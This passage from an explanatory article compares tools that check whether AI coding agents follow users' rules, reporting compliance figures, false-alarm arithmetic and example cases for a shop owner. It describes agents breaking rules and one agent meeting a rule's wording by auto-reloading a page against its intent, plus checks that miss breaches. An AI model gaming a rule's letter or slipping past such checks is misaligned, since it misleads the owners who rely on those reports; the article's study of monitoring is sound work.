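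An earlier test relied more on people, using one person's real corrections to coding agents over about two months, with 29 preferences that two of the researchers had labelled by hand. Six models complied with 31.6% of the preferences without rules, 55.0% with all the rules as text, and 70.1% with structured rules and checks. This supports the main result, but only for one user's preferences.

In a separate trial of TellOnce with 31 clear rules, 19 could not be judged from the available evidence, and the tool declined to check any of them. Of the other 12, only eight got a check that passed all its examples, so an owner would still have to watch for breaches of some checkable rules.

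These tests of TellOnce used simulated users, and no real user, with or without programming experience, worked with it. The team compared the simulation with the behaviour of five AI researchers. It was good at predicting when they would correct an agent, but identified the preference behind the correction only about two thirds of the time. The installable version of TellOnce also does less than the one in the experiments. In Claude Code, for instance, a model's verdict can produce a warning for later but doesn't hold back the reply.

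### Asking the agent for evidence

ZORO, the tool by Ma and colleagues, makes the agent do more of the checking. It attaches the relevant rules to each step of the agent's plan, and the user marks which rules need evidence. The agent can't mark a step as finished until it has submitted evidence that it followed them, such as code or a test result.

In nine programming tasks, agents followed 51% of the rules with an ordinary instruction file and 80% with ZORO. Two software engineers, rather than ZORO itself, judged the results from the code and the chat logs. Compliance rose most for rules about how the agent should work, such as asking before a destructive action, from 35% to 87%. For rules about the code itself, it rose from 59% to 75%. With ZORO, the agent used about four times as much text. Each task ran only once under each condition.

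The 12 experienced coders who tried ZORO could also attach notes to the evidence, and a model used these notes to propose better wording for the rules. After the first task, the coders refined 13 rules that the agent had applied wrongly, and it applied 12 of them correctly in the second task. The study had no comparison group, so the agent might have applied some of those rules correctly the second time even without the new wording.

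A report also has to show whether a rule applied. Each check by Truong and colleagues first looks for something the rule covers. If it finds nothing, it records the rule as inapplicable instead of followed. TellOnce makes the same distinction and adds "unknown" for cases with too little evidence. Many of the programs that Voria and colleagues ran on real commits lacked this step and counted work the rule did not cover as compliant.

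The condition itself can be wrong. Suppose a check on rule 7 monitors only the shop's main customer table. If the agent deletes names from the mailing list, the check will report that the rule never applied. The owner therefore has as much reason to be suspicious of a rule that never seems to apply as of one the agent keeps breaking.

### When the check is the problem

A check can test for something easier to measure than what the rule means. One rule in the ZORO tests required the screen to show changes "without requiring a hard refresh", meaning without the user having to reload the page. The agent wrote code that reloaded the page automatically. This satisfied the wording but lost the user's place on the page, which the people who wrote the rule had wanted to preserve. The code would have passed a check based on the wording. TellOnce's reviewer looks for such differences between a rule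 and its check, but it can't recover a purpose that the author never stated.

False alarms have a cost too, because the agent may rewrite good work or abandon a command it needed. In a small test of TellOnce's model-based checks, they wrongly reported two of 24 pieces of compliant work and missed one of 24 violations. That sounds accurate. But suppose the agent breaks a rule in only five of every 100 cases:

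real violations reported: 5 × 23/24 ≈ 4.8

false alarms: 95 × 2/24 ≈ 7.9

More than 60% of the alarms would be false. If the agent broke the rule in half of all cases, about 8% would be false. The calculation uses very few test cases, but it suggests reserving model-based checks for rules that the agent often breaks or where a single breach is serious. TellOnce lets the agent appeal against a verdict, which may remove some false alarms, although a model also decides the appeal, in another call.

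A generated check can also run without errors and still test the wrong thing, and its author may not notice. Ma and colleagues warn that their evidence doesn't guarantee compliance and that relying on it too much can give developers false confidence. That risk is greater for someone who can't read the evidence.

Checks are still worth using. A programmed check on `npm publish` is simple, and a false alarm would delay the shop by a minute. For rules 4 and 7, the owner should keep the full sentence in the file so that the agent still has the meaning the check may have lost.

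### Examples that an owner can judge

TellOnce's examples could also help people who don't program, if the tool showed them to the rule's author. For rule 7, the owner might see three cases:

- The agent removes a customer's address from the mailing list but keeps the account.
- It deletes one of two duplicate accounts, and the customer has an unfinished order on the other.
- The owner types "delete Maria's account", and the agent does so without asking again.

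The owner would say whether each case breaks the rule. If the owner hesitated, the rule would need another sentence. If a colleague gave different answers, the rule would not yet be checkable. The answers could then be used to test the generated check, which would no longer depend on two calls to the same model agreeing. The owner would not need to read any code, and could start today by asking an agent to invent the cases.
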